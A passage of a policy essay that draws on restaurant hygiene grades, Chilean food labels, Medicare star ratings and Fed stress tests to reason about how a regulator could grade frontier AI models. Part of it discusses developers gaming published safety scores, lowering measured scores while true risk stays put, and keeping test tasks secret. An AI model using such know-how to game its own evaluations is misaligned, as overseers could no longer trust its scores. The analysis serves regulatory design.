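They also found a statistical error. The original model compared foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders and assumed that the two followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. When the model includes a term for this difference and uses the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the effect of grading disappears.

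Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, agreed that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the decline in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible for two reasons. The decline had begun in 1994, and the supposed effect appeared across ten counties within the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of the roughly 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles.

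Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those still stand, but the main evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens no longer does. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and, according to Transparency Policy, found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York. An AI regulator whose red grades cost developers money would face similar pressure to be generous, which is one more reason for someone else to audit its grades.

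### A recipe just below the line

Chile requires food manufacturers to put a warning on the front of packaged foods that exceed set limits. The limits that took effect in June 2016 included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. The government had announced them a year earlier.

Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied breakfast cereals using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers. They surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina to find out what shoppers believed without labels. Demand for cereals with a warning label that people had wrongly thought were low in sugar and calories fell 40% relative to cereals without a warning, and did not recover. Demand for cereals that people already knew were sugary fell only slightly and temporarily. Bayesian updating predicts this, since a warning that confirms what someone already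 believes gives them no reason to act differently.

The detailed figures were already on the back of the packet, so a coarse warning changed purchases that the exact numbers had not. Its position on the front may have mattered as much as its simplicity.

Manufacturers responded too, and many changed their recipes to finish just below a limit. Suppose ten cereals contain 20, 21, 22 and so on up to 29 grams of sugar, and a warning is required above 22.5 grams. Avoiding the warning is worth 30 to each manufacturer, and removing each gram of sugar costs 10, so a manufacturer will remove at most 3 grams. The cereals with 23, 24 and 25 grams all move to 22.5. Those already below the limit have no reason to change, and those with 26 grams or more stay the same because they would need to lose more than 3 grams. This leaves three cereals at the limit and none between 22.5 and 26 grams, a pattern that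 economists call bunching. The average sugar content falls only from 24.5 to 24.05 grams.

In the real cereal market, sugar concentration fell by 11.5% and calories by 2.8%. How far firms respond depends heavily on the cost of changing their recipes. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025) found in *Food Labeling Policies* that manufacturers changed the recipes of nearly all the yogurts above the limits, but only 5% of the cookies. Sweeteners can replace the sugar in yogurt, but cookies made without sugar may crumble. When the limits tightened in 2018 and 2019, products clustered again at the new limits, but only where changing the recipe was cheap. Across all foods, customers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar after the first stage, though this is a before-and-after comparison, so other trends may have contributed.

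Manufacturers did change their recipes, at least for the ingredients that counted toward the limits. In simulations by Barahona and colleagues, the gain to consumers was 70% larger when manufacturers could change their recipes than when neither recipes nor prices changed. The best limit was also stricter than the one that gave shoppers the most information, because a stricter limit gave firms more reason to improve. The regulator in the running example had to set a more lenient threshold than society would like, but if developers can make their models safer, that is some reason to make it stricter.

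The same bunching could happen with AI models. Suppose a developer knows its model's risk, the regulator publishes red above 0.35, and releasing a red model loses the developer 0.1 in business. Suppose too that lowering the risk costs the developer, on balance, as much as the reduction itself, so that bringing a model from 0.40 to 0.35 costs 0.05. This is worth doing for models with risks up to 0.45. Now compare it with a developer that can lower the measured score at the same cost, while the true risk stays where it was:

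| Original risk | Share of models | What the developer does | Acceptable if the risk falls? | Acceptable if only the score falls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 0.35 | Releases under green | Yes | Yes |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.10 | Moves to 0.35, releases under green | Yes | No |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 0.15 | Releases under red | No | No |
| Above 0.6 | 0.40 | Restricts | Yes | Yes |
| Chance of an acceptable decision | | | 0.85 | 0.75 |

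The published scores look identical in the two cases, with a tenth of all models at exactly 0.35 and none between 0.35 and 0.45. A regulator that sees this bunching can't tell from its own scores whether developers have made their models safer. It would need to run different tests that developers had not prepared for.

### Two grades or nine?

Medicare Advantage is the part of US public health insurance in which private companies provide the coverage. The government rates their plans from one to five stars, in half-star steps, based on measures such as preventive care and patient experience.

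Vatter (2022), in *Quality Disclosure and Regulation*, found that new customers were 20% more likely to choose a five-star insurance plan than a two-star plan that was otherwise the same. The rule for awarding stars changes every year, and insurers quickly adjusted the quality of their plans in response. An insurer has little reason to provide more quality than a grade requires, because customers can't see any difference in quality between two plans with the same stars.

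The position of the thresholds matters more than their number. The published version of *Quality Disclosure and Regulation* (Vatter, 2025) estimates that a simple redesign would raise total welfare by 3.7 monthly premiums, and that a pass-or-fail certificate would achieve 98% of that gain. More than half of the gain would come from better plans, and the rest from better-informed choices.

A certificate can do better than full information. Suppose a monopolist would earn 10 with the lowest possible quality, 14 with a quality of 5 and 12 with a quality of 8 if customers could see the exact quality, and that 8 is best for society. With full information, the monopolist chooses 5. If customers can see only whether quality is at least 8, they assume the worst about a product without a certificate. The monopolist then earns at most 10 without the certificate and 12 with it, so it chooses 8. Customers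 lose no information, because they can work out that a certified product has a quality of exactly 8.

Coarse grades have this advantage only when firms can change their quality. In Vatter's 2022 draft, the proposed coarse grades give 7% more welfare than full information when insurers can adjust quality, but full information gives about 58% more when quality is fixed. The advantage of coarse grades also disappears once a market has about five competing firms. These comparisons come from a model fitted to real enrolment and quality data, and no government has tried the certificate.

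Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2026) find in *Optimal Simple Ratings* that even where more detail is better, a few grades can capture most of the gain from full disclosure. For log-concave distributions of quality, two grades capture at least half of that gain and five typically capture over 90%. If quality is spread evenly and supply is linear, the shares are 75% and 96%.

*Digitizing Disclosure* (2018), a field study from San Francisco, compares detail and simplicity more directly. It found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. Adding an alert that appeared only for the worst restaurants cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that got an alert were less likely to get another. The alert was probably also harder to miss than a number, so its simplicity may not fully explain its effect.

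Medicare pays bonuses to insurers with high star ratings, which gives them a stronger reason both to improve and to cheat. These payments rose from $3 billion in 2015 to nearly $13 billion in 2025, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that criticises the programme. Fioretti and Wang (2020), in *Performance Pay in Insurance Markets*, found that highly rated insurers responded to the bonuses by attracting healthier customers, because the rating did not adjust for differences in health. Some companies merged their government contracts to get bonuses they had not earned, according to MedPAC (2020), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. But *Subsidy Design, Price Setting, and Quality Provision*, which studies the same bonuses from 2010 to 2017, finds that linking subsidies to quality raised both quality and welfare, so insurers seem to have improved their plans while also gaming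 their scores.

What the grades measured also mattered more than how many there were. In Vatter's draft, 22% of plans had a lower-rated rival that customers would have preferred on quality, because the star ratings weighted different kinds of care wrongly. An AI regulator that combined cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks into a single colour rating would face the same problem, however many colours the scale had.

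### Showing firms the test

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much capital large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 test, which covers 32 banks, unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by about 30%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The results are a public signal of risk, and they also help determine how much capital each bank must hold.

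*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) examines when a regulator should publish such results, using a model that closely resembles the running example. Banks in the model need to raise enough money from investors to survive. Suppose each bank has an asset worth anything from 0 to 1.6, with every value equally likely, and must sell it for at least 1. If the regulator says nothing, investors pay the average of 0.8 and every bank fails. If it publishes every value, the 37.5% of banks with assets worth more than 1 survive. If it passes every bank above 0.4, the average among those that pass is exactly 1, and 75% survive. When the average across all banks is already above 1, the regulator should stay silent. The rule can get more complicated if banks know what their own assets are worth, because the strongest may refuse to sell at an average price.

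Investors learn from real stress test results, and the details matter to them. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, studied share prices around the 2009 test. Investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short of capital, but not by how much, so they would have learned little from a bare pass or fail. Banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls lost value. Share prices can't show whether the banks then became safer, but Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, cite evidence that stress tests affected how much banks lent and how they divided their lending between safe and risky loans.

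Leitner and Williams ask whether banks should see the regulator's models before the test. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system", but banks complained that secrecy led to costly surprises.

Suppose a bank can buy an asset and knows whether it is good or bad for society. If the bank buys, it gains 1 if it passes the regulator's test and loses 3 if it fails. The regulator's model passes 80% of good assets and 40% of bad ones. A bank that can see the model buys whatever will pass, including 40% of the bad assets. A bank that can't see it needs at least a 75% chance of passing to break even, so it buys only good assets.

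Secrecy can also make banks too cautious. If failing costs 5, the bank needs an 83% chance of passing and won't buy even good assets. The regulator can solve this by making the test easier. If 90% of good assets and 60% of bad ones now pass, the bank buys the good ones and still avoids the bad. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator choosing between revealing its model and hiding it should always hide it if it can freely adjust the pass mark. Partial disclosure can sometimes do better than either. But if banks differ enough and all face the same pass mark, revealing the model is better than hiding it.

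The Fed is moving towards more openness about its stress test. Business groups had sued it over the test's secrecy, and in October 2025 its board voted 6 to 1 to propose changes, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. The Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios. The formal proposal, published in November (Federal Reserve, 2025), would also add a fuller disclosure process to its rules. The proposed scenarios drew only five comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, and in February the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised scenarios much like them. It also froze banks' test-based capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first take public comments on the models into account.

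Publishing its tests has a further drawback for an AI regulator, because a developer could then run them itself and learn its exact score, which would undo the pooling even if nobody cheated. A regulator could publish its cut-off and the kinds of danger it tests for but keep the tasks secret, and it should probably vary them too. Leitner and Williams warn that showing how the Fed's models treat sample portfolios could lead banks to hold similar assets. Similarly, developers that all prepared for the same sample tasks might overlook the same dangers.

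### What carries over to frontier models

A cereal company already knows how much sugar it uses, so none of these cases tests whether pooling affects the rated firm itself. The evidence is more relevant where developers already know their risks and the regulator relies on customers to react.

There the size of the reaction matters. The difference between an A and a B in Los Angeles was about 5% of revenue, which in the running example would be enough only if the developer did not know its model's risk. A developer that did know would have to lose half the value of release, so even the 40% drop for misjudged cereals would fall somewhat short. (Revenue is only a rough stand-in for the value of a release.)

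People avoid a dirty restaurant because they might get ill, but a company that buys an AI model may bear little of the harm if somebody else uses that model for a cyberattack. The buyer might even prefer a more dangerous model because it is more capable. Public grades for AI could therefore have less effect than restaurant grades, unless insurers or large customers have their own reasons to care.

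The Medicare evidence is more relevant because there are few frontier developers, and coarse grades worked best in Medicare markets with few competitors. In 2019 two insurers had 90% of the customers in the average county. But Vatter's argument is about firms that provide too little quality because they face too little competition. AI developers may instead cut safety because they face too much competition, so the pass-or-fail result might not hold for them.

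Fast change is harder to deal with. Chile announced all three stages of its limits at the outset, so firms could plan for the stricter standards. An AI regulator could publish a similar schedule for its cut-off, but it can't know years ahead which tests will still be useful. Arnold Ventures complains that some Medicare measures have "topped out" because nearly every plan does well on them, and AISI's hardest simulated network has already reached that point for the latest OpenAI models. But frequent changes to the tests also cause problems. MedPAC criticised Medicare's moving targets because insurers could not know in advance how the government would score their results.

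It is hardest to tell whether a grade works when the harms it is meant to reduce are rare and severe. Ho and colleagues began their re-examination while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They found that hospital admissions varied too much to reliably detect even a 20% improvement. A single salmonella outbreak in 2014 may have caused admissions equal to nearly a fifth of California's foodborne total in a typical year. With about a dozen frontier models a year and, hopefully, very few catastrophes, an AI regulator could not judge its grades by counting disasters. It would have to look at smaller things that happen more often, such as whether developers delay models graded red, fix the flaws behind a bad grade and do equally well on tests they have never seen.
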